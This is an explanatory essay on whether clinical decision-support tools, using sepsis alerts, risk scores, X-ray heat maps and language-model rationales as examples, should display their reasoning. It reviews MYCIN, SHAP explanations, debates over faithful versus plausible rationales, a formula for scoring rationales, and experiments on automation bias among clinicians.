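# Should clinical decision-support tools show clinicians their reasoning?

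## What decision-support tools can show, and why it matters

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, such as an alert, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a recommended action. Many tools also show a rationale, which here means whatever the software displays as the reason for its advice, such as a rule, a list of risk factors, a colored overlay on a scan or a paragraph of prose. Designers have argued since the 1970s that doctors need a rationale before they will accept a program's advice. Whether a rationale improves doctors' decisions is a separate question that has to be tested, and the answer may well depend on the kind of rationale.

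Sepsis is a good running example because hospitals have tried many kinds of tool on it. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million Americans develop it each year and up to 270,000 die, according to figures cited by Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs (fever, fast breathing, low blood pressure) also occur in many other illnesses.

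### One patient, four displays

Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024) reproduces a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary of the sepsis tool of the same name. The summary includes a sample screen for a 56-year-old patient with a temperature of 39.9 °C, a breathing rate of 63 a minute and a systolic blood pressure of 77. Four different tools would each show a clinician something different about this patient.

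A rule-based alert compares the chart with fixed criteria. For sepsis these are often the SIRS criteria (systemic inflammatory response syndrome), which cover temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white-cell count. Two abnormal values are normally enough to trigger the alert, so this patient qualifies on temperature and breathing rate alone. Hijjawi and Ssentongo describe such an alert at Penn State's medical center in Hershey. When a clinician opened the chart, the alert appeared and listed the criteria that had triggered it. The clinician could then continue to the chart, open a companion tool with suggested tests and antibiotics, or record why the patient did not need sepsis treatment.

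An alert of this kind can also cite a guideline. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) accept SIRS as one of several screening tools. For possible septic shock, which this patient's blood pressure suggests, they recommend antimicrobial drugs ideally within an hour of recognition. They also rate the certainty of the evidence for that recommendation as very low, which an alert that quoted only the recommendation would omit.

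A risk score replaces the checklist with a statistical model. Sepsis ImmunoScore gives the sample patient 92 out of 100, in the "very high" category. Below the score, the screen lists the measurements that raised it, with breathing rate, blood pressure and procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection) at the top, and those that lowered it, such as the platelet count. The model behind it is a random forest: it averages the outputs of 1,000 decision trees, which draw on up to 22 inputs. To obtain the list, the software estimates Shapley (SHAP) values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that contributed to it:

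predicted risk = baseline + sum of the contributions of all inputs

The baseline is the average score in the training data, and a positive contribution means the input raised this patient's score. The contributions show how the model calculated the score, which can differ from how each factor affects the patient's health. For example, the sample patient's white-cell count of 11.5 is slightly high by many laboratories' standards, but it is listed among the factors that lowered the risk, which will seem odd to a clinician who reads the list as a medical argument.

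A clinician orders ImmunoScore once, like a laboratory test, while other scores run continuously. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network in two San Diego emergency departments that recalculates each patient's risk every hour. If the risk passes a set threshold, COMPOSER sends the nurse an alert with the top factors behind the score. The nurse can respond that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already in progress, or that the physician will be notified immediately. The team set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier work at that threshold, only about one alert in five was correct. Commercial tools are also arriving. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced the first FDA clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives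 First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*).

An image classifier could also contribute. No scan shows sepsis itself, but a chest X-ray may show the pneumonia that caused it. Suppose the classifier reports probable pneumonia and overlays a heat map (or saliency map) on the X-ray, with the lower right lung in red. The red marks the part of the image that most affected the output, but it doesn't distinguish between pneumonia, fluid and a collapsed segment of lung, any of which could appear there. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who receives an 87% probability of cancer and a heat map, and still cannot tell the patient what led the computer to that result. Another type of display shows past X-rays with known diagnoses that the model rates as most similar to the new one. The clinician then has to judge whether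 the resemblance is medically relevant.

The fourth tool is a large language model (LLM), an AI model that writes text and can produce both the advice and a rationale in prose. The rationale can read like a colleague's note, as in this invented example for this patient: "Sepsis is likely, probably from pneumonia. The patient has a high fever and low blood pressure, and procalcitonin points to a bacterial cause. Normal creatinine suggests that the kidneys are still working well." Some models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text produced before or alongside the answer. LLMs are already used in live sepsis alerting. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes COMPOSER-LLM, which uses an LLM when the ordinary risk score falls in an uncertain middle range. In those cases, the system alerts the nurse only if the LLM lists severe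 sepsis among its top five diagnoses and finds signs of a suspected bacterial infection.

### Three different things called an explanation

"Explanation" can mean the reason for the advice about a particular patient, the evidence that the tool works in general, or a statement of how certain the advice is. A tool can show any of these without the others, and studies of "explainable AI" do not always test the same one.

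The four displays above mostly give a reason for one patient's advice, but a tool can also show evidence about how well it works in general. ImmunoScore's screen links to information on how its makers developed and validated it, and the FDA (2024) order authorizing the tool requires its labeling to summarize those data. The validation study covered 746 patients at three independent hospital sites and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.81. The AUC is the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an outside evaluation of another sepsis model, already in use in hospitals, which found an AUC of only 0.63. A model that weak could still produce a tidy list of contributing factors for every patient, but the list would not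 show the clinician how often the ranking was wrong.

A model's confidence is easy to confuse with a patient's risk. An ImmunoScore of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis, as the FDA cautions in its summary. Nor does a high score mean that the model was trained on similar cases. COMPOSER separately compares each patient with its training data. If the case is too different, perhaps because someone has mistyped a laboratory value, the tool marks it "indeterminate" and gives no prediction, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. Boussina and colleagues report that this cut false alarms by 75%, a large practical gain even though the display gives no medical reason.

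### Terms for what clinicians do with advice

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | The share of cases in which the clinician's decision matches the advice, counted separately for correct and wrong advice | A doctor starts antibiotics after 9 of 10 correct alerts and 4 of 10 false ones: adherence is 90% and 40% |
| Override | A decision to dismiss the advice or act against it | A nurse selects "no infection suspected" |
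| Appropriate reliance | Following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong | A doctor treats the patient with pneumonia, but dismisses an alert for one whose fast pulse comes from pain |
| Automation bias | Over-reliance on automated advice: following wrong advice (commission) or missing what the tool did not flag (omission) | A doctor gives antibiotics for heart failure because the score was high, or misses a septic patient because no alert appeared |
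| Alert fatigue | Falling attention to alerts when many of them are irrelevant | After a dozen false alarms, a resident closes the next alert unread |
| Faithful rationale | One that names the factors that in fact drove the model's output | The list puts blood pressure first, and the score falls sharply if the pressure is normal |
| Plausible rationale | One that a clinician finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful | A paragraph cites the fever, but the model's answer came from the word "sepsis" in the referral note |

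Researchers need to count adherence to correct and wrong advice separately, because a doctor who accepts everything scores 100% on correct advice but also follows all the wrong advice. They often measure both in vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or imaged cases outside real care. These studies include seeded errors, which are pieces of deliberately wrong advice, to see who catches them. With a tool like COMPOSER, where roughly four alerts in five are false, appropriate reliance mostly means checking the patient and then not treating for sepsis.

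In a 2022 survey about the alert at Hershey, the most common complaint was alert fatigue, reported by 50 of the 80 trainees who knew the alert. Among the 67 who found the alert or its companion tool unhelpful, 50 said that it fired for patients who were not septic, and 46 that it fired for patients already on treatment. Only 13.7% of the invited trainees responded, so annoyed users may be over-represented. The alert showed its criteria every time it fired, but most respondents still disliked it, mainly because of its advice.

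An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and the reverse is also possible. If an X-ray model has learned to associate a portable scanner with severe illness, a faithful heat map would highlight the scanner's label in the corner of the film. Radiologists would not find the label a convincing sign of illness, so the map would alert them to the model's fault. A map centered on the lungs would look more plausible but would hide the fault.

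### MYCIN and the physicians' survey

The idea that medical software should give reasons goes back to MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of rules from experts. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a staining result) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

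The explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, describes a command called RULE that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realized that an English version would help physicians too. They later replaced RULE with WHY and added a second command, HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with MYCIN. In response to a question about whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital, the physician types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection came from outside the hospital, such an organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family. When the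 physician types WHY again, the program prints the next rule up, which needs the family in order to identify the organism. The HOW command traces the reasoning in the other direction, to the basis for what the program has already established. For the point about oxygen, the program cites Rule 27 and its weights. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

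MYCIN drew these answers from a "history tree" that it built during each consultation, recording its goals, the rules it had tried for each goal, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed. WHY and HOW translated entries from this tree into English, so the rationale necessarily matched the steps the program had taken. But the rationale could be incomplete because, according to the retrospective chapter, MYCIN lacked the underlying medical knowledge of why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. Physicians had to look elsewhere for reasons to believe a rule.

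In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians gave their highest rating, 1.42, to the program's ability to explain its decisions. They rated never making an incorrect diagnosis at −0.45, which means only that they did not insist on perfection, not that they were indifferent to accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

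The survey's sample was narrow. Eighty-five respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated physicians, a group with a 41% response rate. They were also rating features of imagined programs, which is weak evidence of what they would do with a real one. One of the survey's recommendations was that explanations should be "understandable and persuasive." A persuasive explanation helps the patient when the advice is right, but it could make automation bias worse when the advice is wrong, and the survey could not test for that.

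### When models stopped being lists of rules

MYCIN explained a conclusion by showing the rule that produced it. Modern risk scores built with a random forest or a neural network depend on internal settings learned from thousands of patients, and no single rule produces the score. A developer could print all 1,000 of ImmunoScore's trees, but no one could use them at the bedside. The rationale therefore comes from a separate calculation about how the model produced its score. Ankolekar describes such methods as after-the-fact approximations, which can sound plausible without matching the model's internal logic.

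How loose the connection is depends on the method. SHAP contributions must add up to the model's prediction, but ImmunoScore's software only estimates them by random sampling, because exact values would take too long to compute. SHAP also has to divide credit between inputs that tend to rise and fall together. On the sample screen, sodium and chloride are both listed as raising the risk, and dividing the credit differently could change their places on the list.

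A language model's written rationale lacks even that constraint. The model generates it word by word, just as it generated the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the rationale names what drove the answer. Researchers have to test for that, for example by changing a detail in the case and checking whether the answer and the stated reasons change together. Fluent medical prose is also probably the easiest kind of rationale to believe. The physicians who ranked explanation first were surveyed in 1980, when MYCIN's explanations were its own rules printed in English, so we can't use their answers to judge how useful an LLM's rationale is.

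## The arguments for and against, and a way to score them

### What a clinician could do with a reason

A rationale gives a clinician something to check against the patient. Suppose a sepsis score is low partly because the heart rate is normal, but the doctor knows the patient takes a beta-blocker, which slows the heart. If the screen lists heart rate among the reassuring factors, the doctor can discount the score. With only the score, the doctor has to guess whether the tool has allowed for the drug. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the same problem in American courts. The risk score COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and many may not know they need to.

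Another argument for showing the reasoning is that clinicians are legally and morally responsible for their decisions, and "the score was 92" is a weak defense after a bad outcome. Patients may also want reasons, which Ankolekar's radiologist could not give. But a rationale written for a doctor won't necessarily help a patient. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) point out in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that an explanation simple enough for patients is likely to be of little use to their doctors.

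Rationales can also expose a model that has learned the wrong cue. Rudin recounts a real case similar to the hypothetical X-ray model that relied on a scanner's label. John Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network was using the word "portable" on X-rays, which described the equipment and not the patient's lungs. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a model had learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. Using the model's predictions to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger.

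In both examples, researchers found the fault while studying the model, with many cases to examine and time to think. A nurse looking at one patient's risk factors during a night shift might well have missed it. These examples are therefore a strong argument for giving rationales to developers and auditors, but a weaker one for showing them at the bedside.

### Accuracy first

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential case against requiring explanations, which Hatherley and colleagues summarize before answering. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilizes mood. Evidence that the drugs worked justified prescribing them. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model that everyone can understand over a more accurate one that no one can, some patients will miss a correct diagnosis.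 London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of benefits that offset the risk.

London also warns that convincing explanations have done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London also reads the asthma case differently from Caruana. On London's reading, the model was right that patients with asthma died less often under standard care, and it would have been useful for finding patients whom standard care was failing. The danger came from using it to decide who needs intensive care, which is a different question. A readable model can encourage that mistake, because a clinician who sees "asthma: lower risk" may take an association for a cause. *To explain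 or not to explain?*, a review of explainability in clinical decision support, lists the same risk.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate model does not automatically make patients healthier, because clinicians have to use its advice and may reject a tool they cannot understand, especially when they are experts themselves. Some also want something other than maximum accuracy. In one interview study, a pathologist wanted software only to point out suspicious regions for a human to judge, and said that it "doesn't have to be very accurate". The argument about adoption is reasonable, but it treats the rationale as a way to get doctors to use the tool, which an unfaithful rationale could do equally well.

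In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues object to the comparison with drugs. They think AI is more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because it can fail in ways the operator needs to recognize. They also argue that developers can both test a tool and explain it, and that an explanation may reveal that a model is clinically implausible before anyone spends money on a trial.

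London's argument is mainly about which model to build. Once a hospital has chosen its model, adding a list of factors to the screen doesn't change the model's accuracy. The list does take clinicians time to read, and it may persuade them when it shouldn't. A reader could therefore accept everything London says about accuracy and still want the list, provided it helps clinicians recognize wrong advice.

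### Reasons produced after the fact

The more direct argument against showing a tool's reasoning is that the reasons shown may not be the real ones. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) distinguish models that people can read directly from "black boxes", whose calculations no one can follow. A black box's rationale typically comes from a second, simpler algorithm fitted to its outputs, and the reason it supplies may have played no part in the prediction. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that clinicians believe they understand the model better when they don't.

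The method can also be unstable. Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation for an image that looks the same, and even an expert may be unable to say why. Babic and colleagues also do not expect such explanations to help much in assigning blame after an accident, since an investigator would have only an approximation of the model to work from. If a system had several opaque components, the investigator would have to piece together several approximations.

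Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and the hospital could use the explanation alone. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while using inputs the model does not. In Rudin's example, the news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may instead have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Heat maps can fail to distinguish between labels. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the map showing why a photograph might contain a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for a transverse flute.

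The claim that every explanation must be wrong seems logically too strong to me, since a summary can omit most of a calculation and still show what mattered most.

 

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a rationale must identify the factors that caused the answer but need not report every internal step. Some after-the-fact explanations could meet this standard, but researchers have to test each method. Barez and colleagues worry that developers skip the test. Of the 35 medical AI papers in their sample, 14 relied on a language model's chain of thought as an account of how it reached its answer.

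Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a related argument in 2021 about the "false hope" of current explanation methods. According to Cinà and colleagues, they argued that explanations can help people study a model's general behavior but not judge its advice about one patient. Clinicians usually can't tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. If a heat map covers the part of the lung that already looked suspicious, the doctor feels reassured, even though the model may have reacted to something else in the same place.

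Cinà and colleagues answer that this applies mostly to images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a radiologist cannot know whether the model detected the kidney in the highlighted area. A glucose level or a body-mass index has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. This is a good reason to expect more from lists of factors than from heat maps, but it doesn't show that the lists are faithful. A doctor may also accept a list just as easily as a map simply because it agrees with what the doctor already thought.

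Cinà and colleagues accept that users are prone to this confirmation bias and recommend training. They note that researchers often misuse p-values, yet no one concludes that science should give up significance tests. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* similarly calls explainability a clinical and ethical imperative, even though explanations may be unstable or misleading, and relies on the clinician to limit the damage. But critics doubt that clinicians can spot a misleading explanation, so this defense needs evidence from experiments.

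At least for riskier devices, Babic and colleagues would rather regulators ask for well-designed clinical trials than for explanations. They also suggest letting clinicians change the inputs and see how the output changes. A doctor could, for example, enter a normal blood pressure and see how far the sepsis score falls. The answer would come directly from the model, without a second algorithm.

### Models simple enough to read

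Rudin proposes building models that need no separate explanation instead of explaining black boxes. One example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm found these rules in data from a Florida county, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 factors.

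Rudin calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and trying again. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the best machine-learning algorithms and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score.

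If Rudin is right, much of the conflict between London and the defenders of explanation disappears for risk scores based on a patient's chart. It remains for scans and genetic sequences, where Babic and colleagues expect that requiring simple explanations would reduce accuracy. Rudin thinks developers can make image models somewhat readable too, but concedes that readable models can take more computation and medical expertise to build. No one has a short list of rules that could replace a large language model.

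Even Babic and colleagues want readable models for some purposes, such as deciding which patients get a scarce dialysis machine. In that case they would give up some accuracy so that everyone can see the rules in advance. But readable rules can still produce bad advice, as the trainees' complaints about the SIRS alert at Hershey showed.

### How to score a rationale

Both sides want clinicians to rely on these tools appropriately, but they disagree about whether showing a rationale helps. Simple arithmetic shows what a study has to measure to find out.

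Let p be the share of advice that is correct. Let a be adherence to correct advice and b adherence to wrong advice, where adherence means adopting the advice, not independently reaching the same answer. In the remaining cases the clinician decides alone, with accuracy h1 when the advice was correct and h0 when it was wrong. Usually h0 will be lower than h1, because cases the software gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

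When the advice is correct, a clinician who follows it is always right, and one who doesn't is right with probability h1. Accuracy in these cases is therefore a + (1 − a)h1. When the advice is wrong, a clinician who follows it is always wrong, so accuracy is (1 − b)h0. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives:

team accuracy = p[a + (1 − a)h1] + (1 − p)(1 − b)h0

Now add a rationale, and suppose that it changes a and b but leaves h1 and h0 as they were. Subtracting the old accuracy from the new gives:

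change in accuracy = p(1 − h1) × (change in a) − (1 − p)h0 × (change in b)

Following correct advice more often helps only in cases the clinician would otherwise have got wrong, so the benefit has a factor of 1 − h1. Following wrong advice more often hurts only in cases the clinician would otherwise have got right, so the harm has a factor of h0.

For example, a tool that is right 80% of the time gives correct advice in 800 of 1,000 cases and wrong advice in 200. If a rationale makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to follow the advice, whether it is correct or wrong, they follow correct advice in 80 more cases. They would have got 56 of those right anyway (h1 = 0.7), so they gain 24. They also follow wrong advice in 20 more cases, 10 of which they would have got right (h0 = 0.5), so they lose 10. The net gain is 14 correct decisions, or 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, even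 though the rationale did not help clinicians tell correct advice from wrong advice.

A rationale that really did help with checking could produce the same gain:

| Display | Correct advice followed (a) | Wrong advice followed (b) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 50% | 50% | 73.0% |
| With a rationale that persuades | 60% | 60% | 74.4% |
| With a rationale that helps clinicians check | 50% | 36% | 74.4% |

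The two rationales would look equally good in a study that reported only average accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that a team can become more accurate by adopting correct advice more often or by getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and that overall accuracy won't show which happened.

The numbers in the example are fairly realistic. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets, four of them medical, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When one person disagreed with the AI, the researchers added the judgment of a second person who had not seen the AI's advice. The second person was right in 71% of these disputes when the AI was right, and in 47% when it was wrong.

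Signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues also use, can separate persuasion from checking. It treats following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(a) − z(b), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. In the table, d′ is zero for the advice alone and for the persuasive rationale, but 0.36 for the rationale that helps with checking. A second measure, the criterion, captures how readily people follow advice overall.

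The criterion can shift without a change in overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 laypeople judged whether sets of words contained a given theme, with different kinds of AI help or none. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people without AI. The estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. This doesn't show how clinicians behave, because word puzzles are very different from medical decisions, but it is a reason to measure the criterion in clinicians.

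Most published adherence figures count every decision that matches the advice, including coincidental matches. In the example, with two possible answers per case, the persuasive rationale would raise matches with correct advice from 85% to 88% and matches with wrong advice from 75% to 80%. Figures of this kind allow a simpler formula, in which accuracy is p times the match rate for correct advice, plus (1 − p) times the share of wrong advice that clinicians did not match.

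The assumption that h1 and h0 stay fixed can also fail. A rationale might draw a doctor's attention to a low platelet count and improve the diagnosis even if the doctor rejects the advice. Or it might distract the doctor from something more important. Researchers can check for this by comparing the accuracy of overrides with and without the rationale.

Persuasion raises accuracy in the example mainly because the tool is usually right. If it were right only 60% of the time, the same 10-point rises would lower accuracy by 0.2 points. Only about one in five of COMPOSER's alerts was correct in earlier work. Among those alerts, the same rises would lower accuracy by 3.4 points if h1 and h0 were the same as in the example.

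The formula so far counts every error equally, but errors in medicine rarely do equal harm. Suppose that each error caused by following wrong advice does w times as much harm as each error that correct advice prevents. The second term of the formula is then multiplied by w, and in the original example the benefit disappears once w exceeds 2.4. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accounts for this difference in harm by defining over-reliance as accepting advice by a threshold that is "too lenient for the stakes".

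For sepsis alerts, the imbalance is often reversed, since a missed case can kill and an unnecessary dose of antibiotics usually does much less damage. When one alert in five is correct, a rationale that merely persuades doctors to treat more often does more good than harm only if missing a case of sepsis is at least 6.7 times as bad as treating a patient who doesn't have it. That ratio is plausible for a patient in shock, but much less so for a stable patient whose pulse is fast because of pain.

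## Experiments with risk scores, heat maps and similar cases

### Wrong advice without a rationale

Wrong advice can badly mislead clinicians even when it comes without an explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

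Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. Accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could send a healthy woman for further tests.

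No one rated the mammograms without a suggestion, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted, so these figures don't show how much the suggestions changed accuracy. The correct suggestions may have raised accuracy to 80% from a lower level, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

A smaller experiment, published in July 2026, did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammography cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed the readers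 also looked at these images slightly less closely with the tool.

With the tool, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 cancer-free cases that it had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it. The tool displayed a suspicion score beside each flag, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In one normal case with scores of 10% and 35%, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

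Experience seems to protect readers from the AI's mistakes, but not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each of these percentages comes from just 30 readings. In the mammography experiment, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labeled images wrong.

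Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons could reduce automation bias. Users might learn some of how it reasons from a rationale on the screen.

### A heat map over the wrong anatomy

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that hope on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They published the experiment in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes it. Each clinician read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two patients without help, with an accuracy of 73.0%, and then six with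 a model's advice. The advice came from a standard model for three of the six and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map on the X-ray.

The standard model raised accuracy over the baseline by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps reduced this loss by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may not have reduced it at all. Even a reduction of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the loss.

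Without heat maps, one patient judged with the biased model canceled out the benefit from about four judged with the standard model. With heat maps, it canceled out the benefit from about two. That would be a useful improvement, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether it is real.

One of the biased models estimated age from the X-ray, but the researchers presented its output as a probability of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or older received high probabilities. Its heat maps highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density indicates older age. Pneumonia affects the lungs, so the maps should have looked clearly wrong, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

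Jabbour explains this by saying that a clinician has to understand both "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". A clinician who took the colors to mean "disease here" would misread the map. The map did not show that age was involved, so a clinician who knew that the colors marked the areas driving the output would still have to work out why bones had affected it, and then decide to disregard the model's number.

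A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not why. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) call this the "interpretability gap" in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Doctors who find nothing relevant in the highlighted area don't know what the model used, and they can easily ignore the map and keep the diagnosis.

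Jabbour's result may not generalize, because a different kind of rationale might have worked. A line of text such as "age over 80 raises the probability of pneumonia" would have stated the bias outright. It might also have failed, since pneumonia is more common in old age and a doctor could find the reason sensible.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) gives the objection some support. It compared several rationales for advice on how far a cancer had spread. In interviews, users reported that one type helped them check individual lesions but did not let them evaluate the logic of the classification. A more abstract display could expose errors in the overall decision, but people found it hard to interpret. Users most trusted the type closest to clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort. If different rationales expose different errors,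 a failure of heat maps doesn't show that lists of factors would fail too. But interviews are weak evidence about what people would decide.

### Does the content of a rationale matter?

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues compared several kinds of rationale for antidepressant recommendations. The 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, each saw 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five scenarios had no recommendation. The other 12 had one, and a third of these recommendations were wrong. One of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient whose hypertensive heart disease made it a poor choice. A panel of five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient, and clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

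Some recommendations came with no rationale. Others came with four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, or with prescribing rules from experts, such as favoring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Still others came with a placebo, a sentence that looked like a reason but gave the clinician nothing to check, because it stated only that the recommendations used the patient's diagnosis codes.

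| Rationale | Mean score, correct recommendation | Mean score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo sentence | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation. They scored significantly worse than this only when a wrong recommendation came with a list of features (0.262). That score was not significantly different from the 0.298 for wrong advice without a rationale, so the experiment doesn't show that the list made wrong advice more harmful. Among clinicians given wrong advice, scores were highest when it came with prescribing rules. This would make sense if clinicians can check a recommendation more easily against a medical rule than against a list of inputs, but it could also be chance.

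Across the mix of correct and wrong recommendations, clinicians' average scores with the four displays were between 0.34 and 0.37, almost the same as with no recommendation. The simulated model would have scored 0.667 by itself, so rejecting correct recommendations lowered the clinicians' scores considerably. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful.

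*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mismatch between opinions and behavior among 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients with sepsis. For some patients, the doctors had no help. For others, they saw colleagues' prescriptions, an AI system's suggested doses, or the suggested doses with a list of the inputs that mattered most.

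The AI's suggestions shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without help, and by 85 ml an hour when the list of inputs was added. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the list. Doctors rated the lists at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the suggestions. Some commented that the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. Because experts do not agree on the right doses in sepsis, the experiment could measure how much the suggestions changed doctors' doses but not whether they improved them.

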